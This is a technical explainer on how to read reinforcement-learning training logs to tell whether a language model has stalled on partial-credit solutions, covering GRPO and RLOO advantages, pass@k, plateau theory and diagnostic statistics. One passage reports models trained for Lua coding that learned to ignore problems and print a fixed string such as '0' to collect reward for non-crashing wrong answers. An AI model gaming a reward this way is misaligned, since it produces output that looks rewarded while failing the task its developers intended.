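# How to tell from training logs whether a language model has settled for partial credit

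## Partial credit, full solutions and what a flat curve can mean

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes an answer to a problem, a checking program scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method suits problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with a set of tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied it on a large scale at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They based the reward on whether the final answer was correct and did not constrain the reasoning. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

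That recipe stalls on problems the model never gets right, because it never earns a reward to learn from. A common remedy is partial credit, which gives a program some of the reward for passing some of its tests. The average score then usually climbs, at least for a while, but it can climb while the model still almost never solves a problem completely. Whoever is paying for the run has to decide what that means. The model may have settled for partial solutions, or the problems may be too hard for it. It may also be a few hundred steps away from solving whole problems, or something in the setup may be broken.

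### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ for every possible output $y$ given a prompt $x$. A rollout is one complete sampled attempt at a problem, from the prompt to the end of the output. At each training step (one update of the policy), the algorithm samples several rollouts for the same problem, called a group. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems, or 1,024 programs per step.

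A rollout's raw score is a poor guide to whether training should make it more likely. A score of 0.7 is good news if the other rollouts scored 0.2 and bad news if they scored 1. So the algorithm subtracts a baseline, and the result is the rollout's advantage. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the baseline. Two widely used successors take it from the group instead. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a rollout with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

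$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The small constant $\varepsilon$, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each rollout with the mean of the other $N-1$:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j .$$

A positive advantage means that the update pushes the rollout's probability up, a negative one that it pushes it down, and the size of the advantage scales the push. (This is the push from the rollout itself. All rollouts share the same parameters, so an update on one also moves the probability of others that resemble it.)

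RLOO multiplies each reward's distance from the group mean by $N/(N-1)$, while GRPO divides it by the group's standard deviation. Within a single group, the resulting advantages differ only in scale, but the two formulas weight groups quite differently. Suppose one group of four rollouts has rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and another has 0, 1, 1 and 1. GRPO gives both groups practically the same advantages, although the gap in the second is ten times as wide. Small differences in partial credit can therefore produce large updates under GRPO. Li and colleagues offer this as a plausible reason why partial credit gave their GRPO runs an early lead that was much weaker under RLOO.

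### One problem with ten tests

Suppose the task is to write a program that counts the pairs of numbers in a list that add up to a given target. Seven of the ten tests use short lists, and the other three use lists of 100,000 numbers. A program that compares every pair needs about five billion comparisons on each long list and runs out of time. A program that goes through the list once with a lookup table passes all ten tests.

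A rollout's partial score is a grade between 0 and 1, here the share of tests it passes, so the every-pair program scores 0.7. Partial reward means training on this score. Binary reward gives 1 for a full solution and 0 for everything else, so the every-pair program gets the same reward as one that does not run. The table gives the advantages for four possible groups of four rollouts. Each advantage is the rollout's reward minus the group mean, without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which would change the sizes of the advantages but not their signs.

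| Partial scores in the group | Advantages under partial reward | Advantages under binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.2, 0 | +0.3, +0.3, −0.2, −0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0 | +0.4, +0.1, +0.1, −0.6 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | +0.225, −0.075, −0.075, −0.075 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The top row shows why partial reward can help. No rollout solves the problem, so binary reward gives every rollout 0, and the group mean is also 0. A group whose rollouts all earn the same reward is called a zero-variance group, and the policy learns nothing from it. Partial reward scores the every-pair program above broken code, so training makes the every-pair program more likely and broken code less likely.

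In the next row, one rollout contains the lookup table, the full solution. Binary reward now pushes down everything else, including the every-pair program. Partial reward still pushes up each copy of the every-pair program by 0.1, because its reward of 0.7 is above the group mean of 0.6. It pushes up the full solution more, by 0.4, but the policy is learning both programs at once.

The every-pair program gets that +0.1 only because the failed rollout lowers the mean. In the third row, another 0.7 replaces the failed rollout, and the every-pair program falls slightly below average. Once every rollout is an every-pair program, partial reward provides no more training signal than binary reward did at the start.

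A high partial score doesn't always mean that a program is close to a full solution, either. Li and colleagues show a real case much like the invented one, in which the task was to compute, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. One sampled program used brute force with enormous integers and passed 84% of the tests before timing out. Another took a more useful approach but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. Partial reward gave the brute-force program the larger advantage, even though the other program was closer to a working solution.

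### Counting full solutions

The average partial score is best read alongside the full-solve rate, the share of rollouts that solve the problem completely. For a hard problem, this rate is often too small to be informative by itself, so researchers also use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled rollouts is a full solution. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A policy that solves a problem once in fifty rollouts has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@64 of about 73%, while one that can never solve it has a pass@k of zero for every $k$.

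Nobody knows $p$, of course. The obvious move is to put the observed success rate in its place, but Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), showed that this gives consistently low values. Their alternative is now standard. Sample $n \ge k$ rollouts, count the $c$ that are full solutions, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

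The fraction is the probability that $k$ rollouts drawn without replacement from the $n$ are all failures. With one full solution among 16 rollouts, the estimate of pass@8 is exactly 0.5, while the obvious method gives 0.40. If fewer than $k$ rollouts failed, any draw of $k$ must include a success, so the estimate is 1.

In the pass@k formula, $n$ counts rollouts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the mistake of using it to count the test cases of one submission, which is easy to make when submissions earn partial credit. Entering the every-pair program's test results as $n=10$, $c=7$ gives a pass@4 of 1 for a problem that no rollout has solved. If $c=0$, the estimate is zero for every $k$, but the true probability may not be. A policy that solves a problem once in 200 rollouts on average will show no success in 128 rollouts slightly more than half the time.

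### Four explanations of one flat curve

In a hypothetical run on the pair-counting problem, the average partial score rises from 0.35 to 0.7 and levels off, while the full-solve rate stays near zero. A policy would produce these curves if it began by writing the every-pair program half the time and broken code the other half, and ended by writing only the every-pair program. The curves don't show why the policy stopped there.

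One possibility is a partial-credit plateau, in which the policy keeps producing partial solutions although it could reach full solutions under another reward or from another starting point. For this to be true of the pair-counting run, the policy must have been able to write the lookup-table program, at least occasionally or after different training, and the rewards it received must have led it elsewhere. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reports such plateaus in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained to write responses that satisfy two constraints at once, one of which might be to start with a verb. Under partial reward, each satisfied constraint earned 0.5. When the model at first satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial reward could teach it only the easier one, while binary reward from the same start taught it both. The paper's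 theory is that the likelier, mediocre outputs draw probability away from the rare good ones. When the two constraints started out about equally likely to be satisfied, both rewards tended to work. But in some other lopsided cases, partial reward taught both constraints quickly and binary reward failed. So a large gap between the easy and hard parts is a reason to suspect a plateau, but it doesn't confirm one.

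Genuine difficulty means that the policy cannot reach full solutions with the sampling and training available, whatever the reward. The lookup-table program would have to be so improbable that no practical number of rollouts would contain one, and practice at the every-pair program would have to make it no more likely. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, report what looks like such a case. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles in a programming language they invented, so the model's earlier training cannot have included solutions. On a harder family of these puzzles, PREPEND, partial reward raised the partial score a little before it levelled off, and the full-solve rate stayed at zero throughout. This shows only that the training they tried failed. Extending the result to any reward is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, since binary reward provides no learning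 signal when no rollout succeeds.

On ordinary coding problems, genuine difficulty may well be a more common cause of a flat curve than the reward. Li and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model once with each reward on 3,521 problems, and counted a problem as solved if any sampled program passed all its tests. Both runs failed on 774 problems, while only 97 problems came out differently under the two rewards. The comparison does not cover other starting points, which the definition of a plateau also allows, and a few of the 774 problems could have faulty tests.

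A flat full-solve rate can also mean that the run is unfinished. The rate can still make a late jump, a sudden rise after a long flat stretch. Some papers call this grokking, a term from earlier work on small networks that memorise their training data and only much later generalise. For a late jump to happen, the policy must already be moving towards full solutions, or finding them at a rate too low to see. With 768 rollouts in a step, a full-solve rate of 0.1% looks like zero on a plot that runs to 100%, yet roughly every other step contains at least one full solution for training to reinforce. Sun and colleagues recorded a jump to near-complete success after about 450 steps below 1%, in a run that had switched from partial to binary reward.

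The last explanation is a fault in the setup, and then the curve may say very little about the policy. Several faults produce the same picture:

- The token limit is too low. Sun and colleagues capped responses at 10,192 tokens and set the reward for a response that had not stopped by then to zero. If the reasoning behind the lookup table takes 12,000 tokens, every try at it becomes a truncated rollout, one that the limit cuts off before the policy chose to stop. It scores 0, while the shorter every-pair program collects its 0.7.
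- The tests are broken. If one of the ten expects a wrong answer, a correct program scores 0.9 and the full-solve rate is zero for ever, however good the policy. In mathematics the equivalent is a parser that misreads correct answers, a problem Shang and colleagues mention.
- The reward does not pay most for full solutions. Say a penalty for length takes 0.4 off the lookup-table program because it is longer. It now earns 0.6 against 0.7 for the every-pair program, and a policy that prefers the latter is maximising exactly what the designer wrote down. Changing how the policy explores would not help.
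- The curve averages over mixed problems. A full-solve rate of 2% over a hundred problems can mean that the policy solves each one once in fifty tries, or that it always solves two and never the other ninety-eight. Sun and colleagues make a related complaint about benchmark averages, in which easy items wash out the small hard subset where late jumps occur.

Each definition depends on something besides the shape of the curve. Whether a run is on a plateau depends on what would have happened under a different reward or from a different start, and whether a late jump is coming depends on steps that nobody has run yet. Genuine difficulty depends on the budget, because a problem out of reach with 16 rollouts per group might be within reach with 1,000. The explanations can also overlap. For example, a run's token limit may be too low for a problem that would be too hard even with a higher limit.

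The cause of a flat curve matters because the remedies conflict. A plateau calls for a different reward or an earlier checkpoint, and more steps of the same training may not help. A late jump requires only more steps. Genuine difficulty calls for easier problems of a related kind, worked solutions to learn from, or a stronger model, and switching such a run to binary reward removes its only signal. A broken test has to be repaired before anyone draws conclusions from the log. Mistakes can also waste a lot of compute. Sun and colleagues needed 16 H100 processors for about three days per 1,000 steps, so at that rate 450 flat steps used a little over 500 processor-hours. A team that stopped at step 400 would have used most of that and missed the jump.

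## Why training can settle on partial solutions, and what that should look like in the logs

On a partial-credit plateau, the policy settles on outputs that earn less than others within its reach, even though a full solution always has a larger advantage than a partial one in the same group. According to Shang and colleagues, an output's effect on the policy depends on how often it appears as well as on its advantage, so a partial solution that appears in a third of the rollouts can have more effect than a full solution that appears in one out of a hundred.

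### Probability times advantage

The analysis concerns a single prompt with a fixed list of possible outputs. Each output $y$ has a number called a logit, $z_y$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}} .$$

In the simplest version, an update on one output leaves every other output's logit alone. (The paper describes each output by a vector of features, and this is the case in which the vectors are orthonormal: they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.) Training then changes the logit of $y$ at the rate

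$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,A(y), \qquad A(y) = r(y) - V,$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward, $V$ is the policy's current average reward and $t$ is training time, a continuous stand-in for the number of small steps. The factor $\pi(y)$ is simply how often the output appears.

A rising logit does not guarantee a rising probability, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. An output gains only if its logit grows faster than the average logit, weighted by probability:

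$$\frac{d \ln \pi(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)A(y) - \sum_u \pi(u)^2 A(u).$$

Here is an example with invented numbers (the arithmetic is not from the paper). The policy writes a full solution with probability 0.01, for a reward of 1, and a partial solution with probability 0.30, for a reward of 0.6. The remaining 0.69 is spread evenly over 100 different failures, which earn 0. The average reward is $0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19$, so the two logits grow at these rates:

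- full solution: $0.01 \times (1 - 0.19) = 0.0081$
- partial solution: $0.30 \times (0.6 - 0.19) = 0.123$

The partial solution's logit grows about 15 times faster than the full solution's, although its advantage is only half as large. The sum in the last formula is 0.0361, almost all of it from the partial solution. The log-probability of the full solution therefore changes at a rate of $0.0081 - 0.0361 = -0.028$, so its probability falls even though its logit rises.

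Under binary reward, the partial solution receives zero reward, so the average reward drops to 0.01 and the partial solution's advantage becomes slightly negative. The log-probability of the full solution now rises, at about +0.011.

Solving the equations numerically under partial reward gives the path below. The last column is the length of the gradient with respect to the logits, which measures how strongly training is still pushing the policy.

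| Probability of partial solution | Probability of full solution | Average reward | Standard deviation of reward | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0% | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.124 |
| 50% | 0.75% | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.147 |
| 70% | 0.46% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.123 |
| 90% | 0.16% | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.053 |
| 99% | 0.017% | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

The average reward triples while the full solution becomes about 60 times rarer. Partial reward also looks efficient for a while, because it raises the partial solution to 90% in about 29 units of $t$, whereas binary reward needs about 100 units to raise the full solution to 50%.

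The full solution loses probability at nearly the same rate as the failures, even though it earns the highest reward. It makes up 1.4% of everything that isn't the partial solution at the start, and still only 1.7% in the bottom row. Once the policy writes almost nothing but the partial solution, the average reward is close to 0.6 and the partial solution's advantage is close to zero. Even then, the full solution in this example starts to rise only when it is at least three quarters as likely as all the failures combined, which would take longer than any real run. (Near the end its log-probability changes at about $0.8p - 0.6q$, where $p$ is its current probability and $q$ is that of the failures together.) With 100 different failures, each one is too rare for its negative advantage to lower its probability much, so the failures disappear hardly any faster than the full solution does.

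*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) also shows that this sort of training can be exponentially slow when the policy almost always gives one suboptimal output. Lowering the probability of outputs with negative advantages mostly raises the probability of the dominant one, and can at first make the best output less likely. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) constructs a problem in which the number of steps needed to leave a suboptimal region grows at least in proportion to the number of possible outputs. A language model has an astronomical number of possible outputs, although many are versions of the same program.

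GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not remove the problem. With one prompt and a large group, it multiplies all the advantages by a common factor, so the policy goes through the same rows of the table at a different speed.

### What the theorem proves

Earlier work had shown that a policy which already gives a suboptimal output most of the time takes a long time to leave it. Shang and colleagues asked when a policy gets into that position in the first place. Their Theorem 1 assumes orthonormal features and an output list with three parts: a best output, a mediocre output whose reward lies between the initial average and the maximum, and bad outputs whose rewards are all below the initial average. Let $p$ be the initial probability of the best output. The theorem compares two runs from the same start, one with the true rewards and one in which the mediocre output earns as little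 as the worst output. It then asks how long each run takes to bring the average true reward to within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the maximum. If $p$ is small enough,

$$t_{\text{true}} \ge C_1\, p^{-14/13}, \qquad t_{\text{no credit}} \le C_2\, p^{-1},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the rewards, the starting policy and $\epsilon$, but stay within fixed limits as $p$ shrinks. The difference between the two times therefore grows without limit as $p$ goes to zero.

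The proof shows the same pattern as the table. With the true rewards, the best output's probability keeps falling until the mediocre output's probability is within roughly $p^{14/13}$ of 1. Nearly every rollout then earns the same reward, so the gradient almost vanishes. Leaving that region takes time at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$. In the other run, every output except the best has a negative advantage throughout, so the best output's probability rises from the start.

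The detailed version of the theorem applies only if the mediocre output starts with a probability above 80%. With the rewards from the worked example, that probability must be between about 94% and 97%, and the full solution must start below about 8 in a million. The worked example starts them at 30% and 1%, so it shows the same mechanism but does not meet the theorem's conditions.

The theorem is also a poor guide to how long a stall lasts in practice. At $p$ = one in a million, $p^{-14/13}$ is only 2.9 times as large as $p^{-1}$, and the constants differ by far more in the other direction. For the example's rewards and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the lower bound does not exceed the upper bound until $p$ is below about $10^{-69}$. The true delay can be much longer than the lower bound, as the worked example suggests. The theorem shows that partial credit can cause arbitrarily long delays, but we need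 other evidence for realistic values of $p$.

In simulations, Shang and colleagues trained small softmax policies with five possible outputs. The mediocre output started with a probability of 50%, and the best one with 5%, 10% or 15%. The rewards were 1 for the best output, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the rest. The policies first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there, and the stall lasted longer when the best output was rarer at the start. When the reward for the mediocre output was −1 instead, the policies moved straight to the best one.

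*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) isolates the effect of the starting point in a simulation with three actions. Two runs both started with 94% of the probability on the worst action. In the first, the best action had 5% and the middle one 1%, and the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. In the second, those two probabilities were swapped. The policy moved toward the middle action first and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. At iteration 5,000, the log of this second run would have shown a plateau, with a jump coming only later.

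### When the partial solution helps

All this assumes that practice at the partial solution does nothing for the full one, which is often false. Programs that solve the same problem share a good deal, such as reading the input and printing the answer in the right format. The general formula for the logit includes this:

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)A(y)\,\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2 + \sum_{u \ne y} \pi(u)A(u)\,\langle \phi(u), \phi(y)\rangle .$$

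Here $\phi(y)$ is the feature vector of output $y$. The inner product $\langle \phi(u), \phi(y)\rangle$ is positive when $u$ and $y$ have similar features and negative when their features point in opposing directions. A common partial solution with a positive advantage raises the full solution's logit if the two solutions have similar features and lowers it if their features are opposed.

Shang and colleagues show that with a negative inner product, the lower bound on the delay becomes larger, and from some starting points the policy never gets past the mediocre reward, even though parameters exist that would make the best output nearly certain. They also show that with a positive inner product and some conditions on the lengths of the vectors, the best output's probability never falls, and the time needed goes back to order $1/p$. If the two outputs are similar enough, giving the partial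 solution a low reward can prevent the policy from reaching the full one, because each update against the partial solution also works against the full solution.

So the theory does not imply that partial credit is always harmful. In the pair-counting problem, the every-pair program and the lookup-table program handle input the same way but use different loops to count the pairs. Whether training on one helps the model learn the other depends on whether the shared input handling or the different loops have more effect on the model's parameters, and we can't tell which by reading the programs.

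### One prompt, exact gradients and a linear policy

Shang and colleagues name three simplifications in their theory.

The theory covers only one prompt, so it doesn't account for transfer between problems. Real training mixes many problems, and a policy may learn the lookup table on an easier one and then use it on this one. The theory also treats a whole output as a single choice. But splitting the work into several decisions does not necessarily help. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a multi-step problem in which the logit of the best action at decision points further from the end of the task keeps dropping through a long initial stage. This is worse than in the worked example, where the full solution's logit at least rises.

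The theory also uses exact gradients, to which every output contributes, however rare. A real run learns only from the rollouts it samples. In the bottom row of the table, a full solution would appear in about one in 370 groups of 16 rollouts, and the rest would not push the policy towards it. Shang and colleagues repeated their simulations with sampled gradients and found similar stalls. According to *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021), sampling can even cause a stall by itself, because noisy updates sometimes concentrate the policy on suboptimal actions.

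The third simplification is a linear policy, in which the features stay fixed and training changes only their weights. In a neural network the features change too, so two solutions that start out unrelated may become more or less alike during training.

It is also hard to decide what counts as one output. Thousands of texts implement the every-pair program, each with a tiny probability. If these texts had unrelated features, none would have enough probability to dominate. The theory fits a language model better if "output" means a kind of solution, whose many versions share features and have probabilities that rise and fall together.

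### Two constraints at once

The instruction-following experiment described earlier, in which partial reward sometimes taught a small model only one of two constraints, tests the idea without these simplifications. Shang and colleagues added the same pair of constraints to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. The constraints came from IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, with 96 rollouts for each of 16 prompts per step. One pair required the model to start the response with a verb and begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Another required it to include exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line.

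Training with partial reward stalled once the policy had learned the easier constraint. With binary reward, the policy learned both constraints in roughly half of the runs and neither in the others. The outcome varied even with a fixed random seed, because GPU computations are not exactly repeatable.

If one response in 10,000 satisfies both constraints and each step has 1,536 rollouts, a full solution appears only about once every six or seven steps, so early luck could plausibly determine whether the policy starts learning to satisfy both. For two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, the effect of partial reward depended in the same way on the initial gap between the two constraints.

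Partial reward did teach both constraints in the paper's own counterexample, the lopsided cases, which used two more pairs of constraints. One pair required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other required a response that starts with a verb and counts from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. Binary reward also taught both constraints in one case but failed in the other. It failed especially often when almost no response satisfied both constraints at the start of training.

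The structure of the reward suggests why the starting gap is an unreliable predictor. Once every response satisfies the easy constraint, rewards are either 0.5 or 1, so partial reward becomes a binary reward for the hard constraint. Whether the policy then learns the hard constraint depends on how often its responses still satisfy it after practice on the easy one. There is no reason for the policy to stall if that practice left the rate unchanged or raised it, but if it pushed the rate close to zero, there are almost no successes to reinforce.

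A case from code generation shows how small the partial reward can be. *Agnostics* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B to solve competitive programming problems in Lua. A program earned 1 for passing all the tests and 0.2 for giving a wrong answer without crashing. During training, the average reward from wrong answers rose clearly faster than the average reward from full solutions. Many of the inspected programs ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", often after the model had announced a "draft". The resulting models solved fewer problems than a comparison model, particularly on held-out problems from the same source as the training set. We would expect these results if a common, nearly worthless output was displacing better ones, though the average reward from full solutions was apparently still rising, more slowly.

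### What to look for in the logs

If a run is stalling in this way, **the full-solve rate should dip before it flattens**, while the average score is still climbing. This is the most distinctive prediction, because the rate can't fall if the policy could never write a full solution. The dip is easy to miss. With 1,024 rollouts per step on problems like the worked example, the number of full solutions falls from about ten per step to fewer than two when the partial solution makes up 90% of rollouts, and to one every six steps at 99%. If the full solution had started at 0.01% instead of 1%, there would have been only one every ten steps at the start, and no visible dip. Averaging over problems can also hide the dip, because gains on easy problems cancel losses on hard ones. The dip is easier to see when the rate is plotted only for problems that the policy solved occasionally at the start,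 and averaged over many steps. A missing dip does not rule out a stall, and a dip can have other causes, such as responses that have grown past the token limit.

**Scores should pile up at one value.** An average of 0.6 can come from a policy that always scores 0.6, or from one that scores 1 half the time and 0.2 the other half. A histogram of the partial scores distinguishes the two, and the position of the spike often shows what kind of output the policy has settled on. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward that gives a program 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The last 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. Under that reward, a spike at exactly 0.6 would mean the policy had learned to print something but pass no tests. The spike is weak evidence about why training stalled, since a policy that can do no better would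 also produce one.

**The spread of rewards and the size of the gradient should shrink**, but late. In the table, both rise a little at first and fall steeply only after the partial solution has passed 70%. A wide spread at the start doesn't rule out settling for partial credit either. Shang and colleagues point out that, in their theorem, training is slower with the partial-credit reward even though its initial variance is larger, because the variance collapses during training. In the worked example, the standard deviation starts at 0.29 under partial reward and 0.10 under binary reward.

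GRPO hides some of this because it divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the advantages in any varied group at roughly the same overall size. From the top row of the table to the bottom, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 21 without that division and by a factor of about 4 with it. The logs should therefore include the standard deviation of the raw rewards and the share of zero-variance groups. With 16 rollouts per group, about 19% of groups contain only the partial solution when its probability is 90%, and about 85% do when it is 99%. An alarm that triggers when most groups have zero variance would come very late, because the full solution has already lost more than four fifths of its probability by the time the partial solution reaches 90%.

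**The easy components should approach 100% while the hard ones stall.** For the IFBench runs the components are the two constraints, and for code they are the individual tests. *Beyond Binary*, a 2026 paper on rewards for code generation, argues that tests differ in hardness and that partial-success rewards have a "cardinality bias" that misguides training. It proposes a weighted sum over the tests as a correction. The pair-counting problem illustrates the bias, because seven of its ten tests check much the same thing. A stalled run would pass those seven almost every time and the three with long lists almost never, for an average score of 0.7. A policy that passed each of the ten tests in 70% of its rollouts, independently of the others, would have the same average, but about 2.8% of its rollouts would be full solutions.

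## When the partial score rises and the full-solve rate stays flat

People usually suspect a partial-credit plateau when the partial score climbs while the full-solve rate stays near zero. As the pair-counting run showed, these two curves alone don't reveal the cause. They are more informative when the log separates failures from full solutions and contains enough rollouts to judge whether the full-solve rate is flat.

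### Separating failures from full solutions

Let $f$ be the full-solve rate and $m$ the average score of the rollouts that fail. If a full solution scores 1, the average partial score over all rollouts is

$$\bar s = f + (1-f)\,m .$$

When $f$ is close to zero, $\bar s$ is practically equal to $m$, so a climbing average means only that the failures are scoring higher. The formula also divides any rise in the average between its two possible sources:

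$$\Delta \bar s = (1-\tilde m)\,\Delta f + (1-\tilde f)\,\Delta m .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change between two points in the run, and a tilde marks the value halfway between the two. If the average score rises from 0.40 to 0.62 while the full-solve rate rises from 2% to 10%, the average score of the failures must have risen from 0.39 to 0.58. New full solutions account for about 0.04 of the 0.22 rise in the average score, and higher-scoring failures account for the other 0.18.

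$m$ does not measure progress on its own, and a fall in $m$ is no cause for alarm while $f$ is rising. Suppose half of the rollouts score 0.9 and half score 0.1, so that $m$ is 0.5. If training turns four out of five of the 0.9s into full solutions and changes nothing else, $m$ drops to 0.23, because it averages only the failures and most of the high-scoring ones are now full solutions.

The formula holds for the partial score but not necessarily for the reward, because a penalty for length or formatting can reduce the reward for a full solution below 1. For each problem, the log should therefore record the checker's result and the training reward as separate values. A batch average can combine problems in quite different states.

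Histograms of the scores for one problem, saved at regular intervals during training, show how the average rose. In the pair-counting run, it went from 0.35 to 0.7. If the policy started with half every-pair programs and half broken code, the histograms have bars at 0 and 0.7 throughout, and rollouts move from the lower bar to the upper one. If it started with programs that passed three or four tests and later wrote some that passed five, six and then seven, the bars move to the right. Both cases end with the same spike at 0.7, but in the first the policy only became more reliable at something it could already do, while in the second it learned to write programs it had not written before. The highest score among the failures on each problem is a simple way to track this difference.

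The histogram can't show more detail than the tests provide. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents that work in a computer terminal, describes tasks on which complete successes were too rare for agents to learn anything from binary reward. *T1* instead rewarded agents for the number of checks they satisfied, which worked only because the training tasks came with many checks for individual requirements. TMax-15k, another collection of terminal tasks, had too few checks for this kind of reward. With two tests per problem, a policy can improve a lot without any change in its partial score.

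### How many rollouts a flat line needs

A full-solve rate of zero is a count of zero, and what it rules out depends on the number of rollouts. If each of $n$ independent rollouts succeeds with probability $p$, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that leaves at least a 5% chance of this is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any higher success rate, at least one success would have turned up more than 95% of the time. The table applies this to the batch size that Sun and colleagues used, 48 problems with 16 rollouts each.

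| Rollouts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | one group |
| 128 | 2.3% | a pass@128 test on one problem |
| 768 | 0.39% | one training step |
| 7,680 | 0.039% | 10 steps |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 39 steps |
| 345,600 | 0.0009% | 450 steps |

The last three rows combine rollouts from different steps, and the policy changes at every step, so these bounds apply to the average success rate over the window. After 39 steps without a full solution, the current policy could still have a success rate of up to 0.39%, because only the last step's rollouts came from it. To show that the current rate is below 0.01%, a team has to draw 30,000 rollouts from a frozen checkpoint. In Sun and colleagues' runs, 39 training steps took a little under three hours on 16 processors, and sampling alone would take less time.

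The bound also assumes that every rollout has the same chance of success, which is rarely true across problems. HAS, the puzzle family in Sun and colleagues' main experiment, has 742 training problems. Suppose a policy always solved three of them and never solved the rest. Its average full-solve rate would be 0.40%, slightly above the highest rate that seems possible under the bound after one step without a success. Yet 82% of steps would include none of those three problems and so would show no successes. The window should therefore cover at least one pass through the training set, which takes about 16 steps for HAS.

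There is much less evidence about any single problem. Over 450 steps, each HAS problem comes up about 29 times, for about 470 rollouts. If all of them fail, the upper bound on its solve rate is still 0.64%. Failures on other problems add to this evidence only to the extent that the problems are similar. Puzzles generated from one template are very similar, but in an ordinary mix of coding problems, 10,000 failures on graph problems provide very little evidence about a string-matching problem.

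The full-solve rate can look flat on a plot even while it is growing. A rise from 0.01% to 0.9% is visible on a logarithmic axis or in the number of full solutions per window, but small counts are noisy. If one window has three full solutions and the next has nine, a split at least that favourable to the second window would occur about 7% of the time even if the rate had not changed. For two and ten, the figure is about 2%. These percentages assume independent successes, so it helps to record how many different problems the policy solved. Nine full solutions spread over nine problems are better evidence of a general improvement than nine solutions to one problem.

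### HAS: a flat stretch that ended in a jump

HAS belongs to DELTA, the benchmark with the invented programming language. Its puzzles are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which robots carry tapes of coloured symbols through a factory. The program must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as BRRR (one blue symbol, then three red), and reject it otherwise. It can use only two kinds of component. A puller removes the symbol at the front of the tape and picks the next component by that symbol's colour, and a painter adds a symbol to the end.

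Before training, the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of these puzzles at pass@128. In one failed attempt at the BRRR puzzle, its program stopped at the first symbol that did not fit, so it checked for BRRR only at the start of the tape. That logic gives the right answer for every tape that either begins with BRRR or doesn't contain it, so it could pass a good share of the tests if written in valid syntax. It fails on a tape like BBRRR, where the program has to return to an earlier stage of the match after a wrong symbol. After successful training, the model wrote a program that does this.

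Sun and colleagues tried three ways of training on HAS:

- Binary reward from the start got nowhere, because no rollout succeeded.
- With partial reward, the share of tests passed rose but levelled off after about 100 steps. The full-solve rate remained below 0.01%.
- The third run, the one with the late jump mentioned earlier, used partial reward as a warm-up before the switch to binary reward and the 450 or so flat steps. The final model solved practically all the test puzzles.

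At the end of the warm-up, the third run's log showed the standard warning sign, a partial score that had risen and then stalled with almost no full solutions.

Counting full solutions helps explain the long wait. At a rate of 0.01%, one appears about every 13 steps, while at just under 1%, about seven appear in every step. A rate "below 1%" can therefore mean that the policy has almost no successes to learn from or that it has several at each update. GRPO also weights rare successes heavily. A single full solution in a group of 16 has an advantage of nearly 4, compared with about −0.26 for each failure.

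A follow-up experiment supports the idea that a shortage of successes caused the wait. Sun and colleagues stored successful rollouts and, when the same puzzle came up again, added the most recent ones, up to three, to the group. The jump came earlier, but the policy then converged more slowly, probably because the stored rollouts came from older versions of it. Replay can only make the jump come earlier if the policy already finds some full solutions during the flat stretch. Showing the policy its failed tests and letting it continue also led to an earlier jump, but made training less stable.

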